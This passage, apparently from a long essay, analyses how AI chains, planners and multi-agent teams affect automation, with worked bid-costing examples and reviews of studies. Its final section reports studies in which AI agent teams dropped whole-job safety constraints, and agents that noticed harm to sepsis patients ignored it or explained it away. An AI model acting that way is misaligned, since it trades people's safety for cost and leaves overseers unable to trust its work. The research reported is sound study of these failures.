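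Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise labour income for the same reason. In the example, an extra hour of the manager's time adds 16 points of output before the firm rents any tools and 36 afterwards. They also conclude that the usual indices of AI exposure, which count how many of a job's tasks AI could do, will overstate job losses.

Higher productivity doesn't guarantee more employment. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains that a firm may hire more people if customers buy much more when prices fall, but will need fewer if they buy about the same amount. A company that automates one of a job's twenty tasks still needs the worker, but automating the last remaining task can save the whole salary. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that workers in O-ring jobs might become more and more valuable until they suddenly aren't needed. In *The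 Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans adds that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the firm then has a better alternative to the worker.

### Whether a planner can remove the bottleneck

These models give good reason to think that a single unautomated step can hold back a large amount of value. According to the integration argument, developers will therefore build planners to release that value. Whether this follows depends on what the step consists of.

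Suppose preparing a bid takes 100 hours of people's time, and narrow tools cut that to 40. The same staff can then prepare two and a half times as many bids. Some of the 40 hours go on coordination, such as moving figures between tools and deciding what to redo. The rest go on visiting the site, meeting the client and having a director review and sign the bid. A planner takes over all the coordination but none of the other work.

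| | Mostly coordination left | Mostly other work left |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 30 hours | 10 hours |
| Site visit, client meetings, sign-off | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| Bids compared with no AI, tools only | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Bids compared with no AI, tools and planner | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| The same, if checking the planner takes 10 hours | 5 times | 2.5 times |

The tools leave 40 hours of human work in both columns. A planner quadruples what the firm can do with its tools in the first column, but adds a third in the second, or nothing if somebody has to spend ten hours checking the planner's work. An estimate of the value that narrow tools can't capture is therefore not enough by itself to show how strong the incentive to build planners is.

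Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people may keep for decades: helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Only the business deal looks like something a planner could take over by thinking and writing well. Rewiring requires manual work, the patient and the children need somebody their families trust, and fans of professional sport mostly want to watch people. These examples are illustrations, not a sample of the economy, so they can't show what proportion of bottlenecks a planner would remove, but they do show that it could be much less than all of them. Strategic awareness would also be useful in negotiating the business deal, so the bottleneck that best suits a planner may call for the more worrying kind of planner.

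A narrow system can sometimes remove the bottleneck. The soldering robot did so at its own stage of production without running the factory. A self-driving car is a larger example, since it could replace the driver without any objective beyond the trip. In his May slides, Charles Jones contrasts Uber drivers, for whom AI may automate every task, with radiologists, whose jobs include many tasks besides reading scans. But he also uses self-driving cars as an example of slow change, more than twenty years after DARPA, an American defence research agency, ran a well-known contest for them in 2005.

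A planner might still help with steps that it can't do itself. It could rule out hopeless tenders before anyone drives to the site, arrange three visits in one day, or send the director a one-page list of the terms that carry real risk. If these measures cut the 30 hours of other work in the second column to 15, the firm could prepare nearly seven times as many bids as it could without AI. But a scheduling tool and a good checklist might provide most of that gain. Nobody can shorten a step beyond a certain point when the law requires a qualified person to review something or the client wants to question the builder in person.

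The benefit of automating coordination also depends on whether it is currently done badly or is merely expensive. If a firm's bids keep contradicting themselves, a competent planner could greatly improve them. If the firm already has an excellent bid manager, the planner would mainly save the manager's time, and an occasional serious mistake could cancel that saving. With nine other steps at 0.99, replacing a manager who coordinates at 0.98 with a planner at 0.90 would lower the result from 0.90 to 0.82. On a £5 million contract, that difference could easily exceed the manager's salary.

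The planner side's case is therefore strongest where coordination takes up much of the remaining time, or where people do it badly. How often that happens depends on how hard it is to hand work over. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* describes two ways automation can shift Demirer and colleagues' trade-off between handing work over and paying for broader jobs. Automation makes a job easier to split when the machine has standardised interfaces, but it can make the job broader when operating the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the case.

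## When handing work over costs more than doing it in one run

The trade-off between handing work over and making each job broader is much older than AI. Economists have used it to explain both the size of firms and the number of specialists inside them.

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because buying each piece of work on the market is costly. A builder who hired a different freelance estimator for every bid would have to find one, agree a fee and explain the job each time. Employing an estimator avoids most of this, but organising employees has costs too. A firm should therefore grow until doing one more piece of work inside costs as much as buying it outside.

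Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy similarly argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) that the cost of coordinating specialists often limits the division of labour more than the size of the market does. Adam Smith had argued that market size was the limit, since a village can't keep a specialist in roof trusses busy. If B(n) is the benefit of dividing work among n specialists and C(n) is the cost of coordinating them, the best n is where a further specialist would add as much to C as to B. Lower coordination costs should therefore lead to finer specialisation. The dispute over narrow tools is much the same problem, with AI systems as the specialists. Drexler expects C to be low, while the integration argument assumes it is high.

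Demirer and colleagues apply this reasoning to jobs inside a firm. They add that AI can do several steps in a row without anyone checking the work in between, a possibility the older theories didn't cover. Peyman Shahidi, a member of the team, told MIT Sloan that they wanted to understand "AI's effect at a broader system level," not only on single tasks.

### Steps, tasks and jobs

In their model, a step is the smallest unit of work, and a task is the smallest unit of *human* work. A job is a block of consecutive tasks that one worker does. The firm chooses one of three modes for each step:

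- Manual: a person does the step without AI.
- Augmented: AI does the step and a person checks the result.
- Automated: AI does the step and its output goes straight into another AI step, with no check in between.

A step can be automated only as part of an AI chain, a series of consecutive steps that AI does with a human check only at the end. The last step is augmented, because a human checks it, and the earlier ones are automated. The data scientist from the start of the paper might ask AI to fetch the data, build the analysis and draft the report, and then read only the report. The data scientist would handle those three steps as one task, so the job's five steps would become three tasks.

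To find what a chain costs, let t be the time a person needs to write one prompt and check the final result, and let qᵢ be the probability that AI gets step i right. If failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. Something that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, and the worker repeats the chain until it works, so

expected time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

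The success rates multiply as they do in O-ring production, but here a failure costs another attempt and doesn't spoil the product.

Suppose a workflow has three steps, each with an independent probability q of success, and each prompt and check takes 10 minutes. Checking and retrying each step separately takes 3 × 10/q minutes on average. Running all three as a chain, checking only the final result and restarting after a failure, takes 10/q³ minutes on average.

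| Success rate of each step | Three separate checks | One chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 0.7 | 43 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 0.5 | 60 minutes | 80 minutes |

When AI does three equal steps in one run, a person checks the result once at the end instead of after each step, but each attempt is more likely to fail. The single run takes less work overall when AI gets each step right more than about 58% of the time.

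In longer workflows, the best chain length depends on q, the success rate of each step. A chain of k equal steps takes an average of 10/(k × q^k) minutes per step, so adding one more step lowers the average as long as q is greater than k/(k + 1). At a success rate of 0.9, the best length is nine or ten steps, and a ten-step chain takes 29 minutes, compared with 111 minutes for ten separate checks. At 0.99, the best length is 99 or 100 steps.

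These "best" chains usually fail. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a ten-step chain succeeds only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, a hundred-step chain succeeds only 37% of the time. A firm should accept such odds only if the final check catches every failure and a failed attempt wastes nothing except the checker's time. Both conditions hold in the model, but a firm can't safely assume either for a £5 million bid.

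### Why AI can take over a step that a person does better

The ordinary rule for dividing work is to give each step to whoever does it more cheaply. Chaining can overturn that rule.

Suppose AI prepares a schedule correctly 95% of the time, works out the price correctly 80% of the time, and writes up the price correctly 95% of the time. Each round of prompting and checking still takes 10 minutes. Considered alone, the pricing step should go to the estimator, who can do it by hand in 5 minutes, while using AI would take 12.5 minutes on average.

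Leaving it there splits the work into an AI schedule with a check, manual pricing, and an AI write-up with another check:

10/0.95 + 5 + 10/0.95 ≈ 26 minutes.

Giving all three steps to AI and checking only the write-up takes

10/(0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14 minutes.

If the estimator does the pricing, the run is interrupted and somebody has to check the schedule before pricing can start. That interruption costs much more than the estimator saves. In this example, keeping pricing in the AI chain is cheaper unless the AI's success rate at pricing falls below about 43%.

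Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time.

| Step | Time by hand | Time per AI prompt and check | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 0.90 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the last, for a total of 35.4 units of work. Having AI do all three in one run takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units on average. The run fails about three times in four, but each attempt requires only the quick check on the last step, and the worker avoids 25 units of work at the start.

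AI takes over the middle step here only because of the step before it. Chaining just the middle and last steps would cost 14.8, compared with 10.4 for doing the middle step by hand and using AI for the last. Giving the middle step to AI is worthwhile because it connects an expensive step that AI does reliably to a final result that is quick to check.

The paper proves that giving a step to AI can be cheaper, depending on the neighbouring steps, however much better a person is at it. It also proves that making AI more reliable at that step or either of its neighbours never returns the step to a person. Both results hold the rest of the workflow fixed, so they don't determine what would happen to a step if the firm reorganised the whole workflow.

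### Why the order of the steps matters

If chaining is valuable, so is having AI-friendly steps next to each other. Another example in the paper has four steps. Two are hard for AI, which succeeds at each 30% of the time. Each of these takes a person 6 minutes, while a prompt and check takes 3.5. The other two are easier for AI, which succeeds at each 70% of the time. Each of these takes a person 8 minutes, while a prompt and check takes 6.

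A single easy step isn't worth giving to AI, because it would take 6/0.7, or 8.6 minutes, compared with 8 by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does everything manually in 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are consecutive, a chain does both in 6/(0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2 minutes, instead of 16, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Reordering the same steps therefore takes the firm from using no AI to using it for half of them.

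The paper measures this with a fragmentation index, which is the average cost of the plan a person would follow if they could foresee which steps AI would get right at the first attempt. They would chain every unbroken run of successes and do each remaining step in whichever single-step mode cost less. The index tends to be lower when the steps AI does well are next to each other. It roughly tracks the cost of the firm's best plan, but the proof in an earlier version of the paper guarantees only that the best plan costs between 0.8 and 8 times the index.

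Chaining also makes the gains from better AI uneven. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes for each of three steps, and each prompt and check takes 10 minutes.

| AI success rate per step | Cheapest arrangement | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Everything manual | 45 minutes |
| 0.5 | Everything manual | 45 minutes |
| 0.6 | Two steps in a chain, one manual | 43 minutes |
| 0.7 | One chain of three | 29 minutes |
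| 0.8 | One chain of three | 20 minutes |
| 0.9 | One chain of three | 14 minutes |

Improving the AI's reliability from 0.3 to 0.5 saves nothing, but improving it from 0.6 to 0.8 saves about 23 minutes. The firm never wants to use AI for just a single step. Demirer and colleagues suggest this pattern is one possible cause of the productivity J-curve. It also gives AI developers a reason to keep improving reliability even when customers seem to gain little, since the next improvement might make it worthwhile to use AI for whole chains of steps.

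### What a hand-off costs

So far one worker has done all the human work. Over a longer period the firm can also redraw its jobs, which is where the trade-off described by Becker and Murphy comes in. In the model, a worker's hourly wage is the sum of what each skill in the job costs. A worker who passes unfinished work to somebody else also spends time handing it over. So a job that covers n tasks costs

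(c₁ + … + cₙ) × (t₁ + … + tₙ + h),

where c is the hourly cost of the skill for each task, t is the time each task takes, and h is the hand-off time at the end of the job. The last job in the workflow has no hand-off.

The paper uses three tasks to show how the firm chooses its jobs. The same reasoning works with invented figures for the building firm:

- Estimating takes 3 hours and a skill that costs £40 an hour.
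- Writing up the price takes 1 hour and a skill that costs £20 an hour.
- The legal check takes 2 hours and a skill that costs £80 an hour.

Handing an estimate to a separate writer takes 4 hours, because only the estimator knows the reasons for many of the figures. Handing the finished text to the lawyer takes half an hour.

| Jobs | Cost if hand-offs take no time | Cost with these hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
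| Three separate jobs | £300 | £470 |
| Estimating and writing together, legal check separate | £400 | £430 |
| Estimating separate, writing and legal check together | £420 | £580 |
| One job | £840 | £840 |

If hand-offs take no time, one task per job is always cheapest, because the firm never pays a lawyer's rate for writing. With the hand-offs included, combining estimating and writing is cheaper, even though the firm must pay £60 an hour for somebody who can do both. Avoiding the 4-hour explanation saves more than the higher wage costs. The paper's example also puts the first two tasks in one job and the third in another.

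The model probably exaggerates the cost of broad jobs, because an estimator who also writes well doesn't earn an estimator's salary plus a writer's.

AI could make it cheaper either to separate jobs or to combine them. If it wrote up the reasons behind each estimate and cut the long hand-off from 4 hours to 2, three separate jobs would cost £390 and become the cheapest arrangement again. But AI could also do the estimating and writing as one chain. Suppose each attempt takes a person an hour to prompt and check, and half the attempts succeed. In the model, that person needs only the skill to check the last step, which is writing, at £20 an hour. With an average of two attempts and a half-hour hand-off to the lawyer, the chain would cost 20 × (2 + 0.5) = £50, and the total would fall to £210.

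Most of that saving comes from letting someone who can't estimate approve an estimate. This might be reasonable if that person can spot a wrong price by reading the written text. Otherwise, the firm still needs the estimator and loses much of the saving.

Demirer and colleagues don't predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower. They see hand-off costs as the part of coordination that AI can't fully take over, because it depends on tacit knowledge and social skill. But their model includes hand-offs only between people, so passing work from one AI step to the next costs the firm nothing.

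### Three tests on real occupations

The paper tests the chaining model on 872 American occupations. It treats as steps the roughly 18,000 entries in O*NET, a US government database that lists what people in each occupation do. Human raters in an earlier study had judged which steps a language model could help people do in half the time or less. Data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude models showed that people were using AI for about 13% of the steps. O*NET doesn't record the order of the steps, so the team used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to arrange each occupation's steps in a typical sequence.

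To test whether the order of the steps mattered, they randomly reshuffled the steps within each occupation 1,000 times and repeated the calculations. A pattern that appeared just as strongly in the reshuffled data would not depend on the order.

The first prediction was that steps done with AI should come in unbroken runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long, at the extreme upper end of what the reshuffles produced. That is good evidence of clustering, but the runs were so short that at least 55% of them must have been single steps. The conversation data came out in 2025, so they can't show how long the runs became once firms started using the agents of 2026.

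The second prediction was that a step should be more likely to involve AI when the steps next to it do. The team compared similar steps in different occupations, such as analysing research data as an astronomer and as a statistical assistant. A step was about 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI when the step immediately before it did, and the figure for the step immediately after was about the same. Comparing only within related occupations, or only within the same kind of activity, reduced the difference to between 4 and 6 points, which is still substantial given an overall rate of only 13%. Steps two places away made almost no difference after these adjustments.

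The third concerned dispersion. If two workflows have the same share of AI-suitable steps, people should use AI less in the one where those steps are more scattered. The measure of dispersion is simpler than the fragmentation index. It assumes AI does every suitable step, counts each run of neighbouring AI steps as one piece of work and every other step as its own piece, then divides the number of pieces by the number of steps. A five-step workflow with two AI-suitable steps would score 4/5 if those two were next to each other and 5/5 if they were apart.

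The October 2026 version of the paper finds no clear effect across the 872 occupations. A one-standard-deviation increase in dispersion went with a fall in AI use of 0.01 to 0.09 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier version reported a statistically significant effect for the same occupations. That version counted steps that need extra software as suitable for AI when it measured dispersion, but not when it adjusted for how much of the job AI could do. Occupations with many such steps would have looked less dispersed, and people in them might have used more AI simply because AI could do more of their work. The October version uses the same list of suitable steps for both calculations, which may be why the effect disappeared.

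Further evidence for dispersion comes from a second dataset of 525 groups of business processes. The American Productivity & Quality Center, a benchmarking organisation, had working groups of practitioners list the activities in the order people do them. In three versions of the analysis, the effects were −0.35, −0.26 and −0.34, all statistically significant. But the team inferred AI use from O*NET entries with similar wording rather than observing it, so neighbouring activities with similar descriptions may have received similar labels whether or not people chained them.

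### How far the tests support chaining

The generated sequences are only partly accurate. The team shuffled 345 lists of activities that practitioners had put in order and asked the language model to restore the order. Its answers had an average Kendall's τ of 0.53 with the originals. τ is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for random ones, so the model put roughly three-quarters of all pairs in the practitioners' order. It recovered the complete sequence for 24% of the lists. Perfect agreement was not possible because some lists, such as one of alternative kinds of corporate deal, have no true order.

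A more basic difficulty is that O*NET lists the tasks in an occupation, which don't always form one workflow. The entry for allergists has sixteen steps, including continuing education. People use AI for four of them, and each of the four has manual steps on both sides. If the list is limited to steps that at least half of allergists do every hour, seven remain, and two of the AI steps become neighbours. The average run of AI steps rises from 1 to 1.33, although nobody has changed how they work. When the team repeated all its tests on lists shortened this way, the effects of neighbouring steps almost always kept the same sign, but many results became too imprecise to rule out chance.

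Demirer and colleagues describe the results as associations and don't claim that one AI step causes the next. They also acknowledge that the data cover only Claude. They say they had to count a step as manual if Anthropic had withheld the details of every conversation about it, even though somebody had used AI for it.

A larger gap between the evidence and the theory is that the study counts any two neighbouring steps that people do with AI as a chain. A public relations specialist might draft a press release in one conversation, check it, and then write the social media posts in another. Those would be two augmented steps, not a chain. Anthropic's data separate conversations in which people mostly delegated the work from those in which they worked on it with the model, but don't show whether anybody checked the result. When the team looked only at steps that people mostly delegated, the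 neighbour effects were smaller and often not statistically significant. So the tests provide fairly good evidence that AI use clusters, but much weaker evidence that people skip the checks in between.

### Free connections and cheap checks

The most important assumption for the integration argument is that connecting one AI step to the next costs nothing. The paper justifies part of this by noting that many firms pay a fixed subscription for AI, so an extra run adds nothing to the bill. This accounts for the cost of running the AI, but not the cost of making an estimating tool read the scheduling tool's files.

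Maintaining the connections between tools can easily take more time than chaining them saves. In the first example, a chain of three steps, each with a 90% success rate, saved about 20 minutes per bid compared with checking each step separately. If maintaining the two connections takes 20 hours a year, the firm needs to prepare about 61 bids a year to recover that time. Unreliable connections matter less here, provided the final check catches the errors. If each connection works correctly only 80% of the time, the chain takes 21 minutes instead of 14, which is still less than the 33 minutes needed with separate checks.

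The other assumption that favors chaining is that checking a whole chain takes no longer than checking its last step. Demirer and colleagues mention in a footnote that longer chains could take longer to check, but argue that chaining would still save time if the extra checking took less time than doing the added step on its own. The limit can be lower than that, because the worker repeats the extra checking after every failed attempt. In the same three-step example, each step takes 11 minutes on its own, but chaining stops saving time once each earlier step adds more than about 7 minutes to the check.

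The case for having the chain absorb the estimator's pricing step is even more fragile. If the schedule and the price each add 5 minutes to the final check, the chain takes 20/0.722, or about 28 minutes. Leaving the pricing to the estimator takes 26 minutes, so it is faster to give the step back.

Checks can also miss things. Suppose a reviewer who reads only the finished bid catches 80% of failed attempts, while a reviewer who looks at each step catches 95% of the failures there. With three steps at 0.9, about 7% of the bids that pass the single final check will be wrong, compared with under 2% of those that pass three separate checks. The chain still saves about 20 minutes a bid, but a wrong bid that costs more than six and a half hours of work to put right would wipe out the saving. Losing a contract costs far more than that. (Some real chains are also better than the model allows. If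 the reviewer can see where a run went wrong, AI can restart from that step and needn't repeat everything.)

Even if connections were free and checks were perfect, the result would favour unbroken chains of AI steps, but those chains would not need a planner. A fixed pipeline of six narrow tools could form such a chain, and so could one language model following six fixed instructions in turn. In both cases, the firm chooses in advance where a person will check the work.

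That choice is also easy to make if the firm knows the times and success rates. It can find the cheapest way to finish the first step, use that to find the cheapest way to finish the first two, and so on. Ten steps allow 10,946 different arrangements of manual steps and chains, but this method needs only 65 comparisons, which a spreadsheet could do instantly.

The paper's model doesn't cover the September amendment, because the amendment changes which steps the bid needs and the model holds them fixed. The paper therefore can't show whether a planner would handle the change better than a bid manager. It does suggest that stopping for a person can be expensive even when the person does their step very well. A firm with separate AI tools can avoid those stops only if the tools can pass work to each other cheaply and without losing much of it. If they can't, a single system that does all the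 steps itself has an advantage that the model leaves out.

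## Whether several AI components work as well together as one agent

Getting two software tools to pass work to each other used to mean paying a programmer to write a connector for that pair. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI systems to other software. The maker of a scheduling tool, for example, runs a small program that lists the tool's functions, describes each in ordinary language and specifies its inputs. Any AI application that supports the protocol can read the list, call a function and receive the result.

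A common format saves more connectors as the number of products grows. Without one, connecting five AI applications to twenty tools would take a hundred separate connectors. With one, each product needs a single connector, for a total of twenty-five.

Strict formats also address some basic failures. *MASLab* (2025), a collection of software for testing systems with several AI agents, includes an unusually bad case in which a system had to list its team members in a fixed format. When it ran on a small open model, 57% of its failures on a set of maths problems were formatting errors, and the rest were wrong answers.

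### What the connection doesn't carry

A format can specify that a school's "completion date" is a date without settling whether it means the day the builders leave or the day the pupils arrive. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that had trouble logging in to a service because its "username" was really a phone number. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) says that MCP exposes agents to unfamiliar tools whose descriptions vary wildly in quality, and that a bad description could lead an agent to take a completely wrong approach.

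Context can go missing even when every description is good. The firm's file of client questions may have a good MCP connection, but the scheduling tool won't search it for a promise about weekends unless someone has thought to set that up.

The protocol also leaves open who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose the scheduling tool counts in calendar days and the estimating tool assumes working days. Both will report success, and the price will be wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that AI judges disagreed about the causes of failures even when given the same outputs. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, because interactions can produce failures that no single component shows.

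### Letting AI write the connections

Language models can now write much of the connecting code, including the file converter that the firm would once have needed a programmer to write. They can also repair connections. Anthropic built an agent that tests a flawed MCP tool dozens of times, works out why it fails and rewrites its description. Other agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time because they avoided most of the mistakes.

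Cheaper code also lowers the cost of a planner, which has to connect to the same schedules, price lists and inboxes. Suppose joining the firm's tools costs £30,000 a year, including £15,000 for connecting code, and a planner costs £10,000, including £4,000 for code. If AI cuts the cost of the code by 80%, joining the tools falls to £18,000 and the planner to £6,800. The planner's advantage shrinks from £20,000 to £11,200 because the separate tools needed more code. But a firm that joins separate tools still pays the other £15,000 for explaining, checking and redoing work, and whether AI components can do those things for each other is a separate question.

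### Divided roles and divided training

Developers can split a job between AI components in two ways. In a system with divided roles, the components are copies of one general model with different instructions, such as one to manage and another to write. In a system with divided training, the components are models that have learned different things, such as one trained on building costs and another on contract law. CAIS could include both. Drexler's case for specialisation depends mostly on divided training, but nearly all the experiments test divided roles.

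Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) mention in *Worse Together* that OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, came from a large number of agents working together. Mathematics suits teams unusually well because software can check a formal proof and reject a bad step before anyone builds on it. A school bid can't be checked this way, so the apparent success of divided roles in mathematics may not carry over to it.

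### Parallel and sequential work

Cemri and colleagues provided an early catalogue of how teams of AI agents fail. Expert annotators read records of 150 runs and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. The full collection has more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks. It does not show how often a single agent would have got the same jobs right, and the models were old ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

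*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) directly compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the same tools and prompts. In the multi-agent arrangements, the agents worked separately and had their answers pasted together, worked under an orchestrator, debated as equals, or had both an orchestrator and direct discussion. The comparison covered six sets of tasks and 260 configurations, with one model no longer available for two of the sets. The table gives average success rates for five of the six sets.

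| Tasks | One agent | Agents under an orchestrator | Agents debating as equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Averaged over all six sets and all four kinds of team, dividing the work made almost no difference, but there was a large gain in finance and a large loss in Minecraft. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and none of them needed the others' findings until the end. In Minecraft, each action changes which materials the player has left, so the next step depends on the last.

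The school bid contains both kinds of work. The firm can get quotes for bricks, windows and boilers in parallel, but responding to the September amendment is mostly sequential, because the price depends on the schedule and the penalty allowance depends on both. These results suggest that a team would help with the quotes but might do harm with the amendment, which was the part that made a planner look attractive.

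The Minecraft result probably exaggerates the harm. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. A sensible manager would have given the whole job to one agent. Orchestrators could learn when not to divide a job. A statistical model in the study, using features such as the number of tools and a single agent's success rate, picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the configurations held back to test it.

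Every arrangement had about 4,800 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per attempt, so a team had to split among several agents what a single agent could use alone. An orchestrated team took about 28 turns on average, compared with 7 for a single agent. This is good evidence that dividing work among agents wastes computing when it is scarce, but weaker evidence about teams with plenty of it.

Kim and colleagues estimate that agents working separately amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. They calculated these figures from the extra work visible in the records of runs, so 17.2 is not the increase in failed tasks. Separate agents failed at 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents.

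The most robust finding was that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. If this holds for newer models, some jobs will stop being worth dividing among agents as general models improve, while harder jobs will presumably become worth dividing, much as Shah expected of structured systems. However, the newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

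*CooperBench* (2026) found a similar loss in programming. It had either one agent add two features to a program or two agents add one each. The pairs did worse than the single agent with every model. Success fell further as more agents were added, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

### Buying better results with more tokens

In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent plans an investigation, starts several other agents that search at the same time, and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the searchers, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's own tests. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The agents split up the list and found all the board members, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

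The team also used far more computing. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so the team uses nearly four times as many as the single agent. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from extra computing rather than from teamwork itself. Teams do make the extra computing easier to use, because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once and each searcher starts with that capacity unused.

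For the building firm this cost would be trivial. If a single agent used £10 of tokens on a bid, a team would use about £38, on a contract worth £5 million. Anthropic's other caveat is more serious. It found that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend on each other in many ways, such as most programming. Bidding for a school requires at least as much shared context and coordination.

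Even in research, the lead agent delegated badly at first. Early versions started fifty searchers for a simple question. When the lead asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage" with little further detail, one searcher investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The engineers fixed this by having the lead give each searcher an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. An AI system did the coordination work of writing these instructions, but only after people had worked out what they should contain.

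### One writer and several advisers

In June 2025 Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, advised developers not to build teams of agents. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines asking such a team for a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One agent misunderstands its task and builds a background that looks like Super Mario, while another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

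Yan argued that giving both agents the full request wouldn't be enough, because every action involves unstated decisions. Two agents may each choose a sensible visual style, but the styles may clash. He recommended that agents share their complete working history, not only messages, and that developers rule out by default any design in which agents might make conflicting decisions. For most jobs, that meant one agent working through the steps in order, with another model compressing its history if the job got too long.

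Ten months later he had partly changed his mind. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that some teams of agents now work well in Cognition's products, provided that only one agent makes changes and the others contribute advice. In the most successful team, which is also the simplest, one agent writes code and a second reviews it, finding an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The review worked best when the reviewer had not seen the writer's history, because it had less text to keep track of and was free to question instructions that the writer had accepted.

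This is an exception to the rule about sharing everything. For the building firm, it suggests that a fresh AI reader might catch problems in the finished bid that the system that wrote it would miss. That reader would still need access to the answers sent to the client, because without them it would not detect the problem with the promise about weekends.

Yan remains sceptical of large groups of agents that negotiate freely. He notes that the famous demonstrations, such as teams of agents writing a web browser or a compiler, had a simple test of success that most real software lacks. Cognition sells a version of Devin that manages other Devins, but getting it to work took a lot of effort. The manager agents gave overly detailed orders about code they hadn't read, and agents assumed that the others knew what they knew. One problem he lists as still open, which the September amendment poses,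 is how an agent can get a discovery to the other agents whose work should change as a result.

### When nobody owns the whole job

A team of AI agents can also do each part of a job well but neglect requirements that apply to the whole job. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on twelve consulting and software tasks. The teams served the client's business goals better but paid less attention to ethical requirements. Agents given a narrow sub-problem tended to drop constraints that applied to the whole job.

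*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

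The study compared a single agent that did all the work with a team in which a project manager divided it among eight programmers, all nine of them copies of the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. Missing more cases also saved money, so the teams' software wasn't simply worse. It traded detection for lower costs, perhaps without any agent having chosen that trade-off.

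Another AI model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had done three things: tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Agents that noticed a problem sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but after a statistical adjustment for those three behaviours the difference was only 4 points and could easily have been chance. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, a psychology term for bystanders each leaving it to the others to help.

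Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems across the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Combining two measures worked best, and brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. One programmer was made responsible for safety, with authority to change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The written requirements seem to have made agents more cautious without making them test more, which may be why the combination beat either measure alone.

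On a second task, a program for recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The combined remedy again did best, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

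The successful remedy takes only a document and a change to one agent's instructions, which is encouraging for anyone who wants coordination to be easy. It also closely resembles hiring a bid manager, because somebody has to be responsible for the whole bid, see all of it, and have the authority to overrule the people who wrote the parts.

### Agents that serve different people

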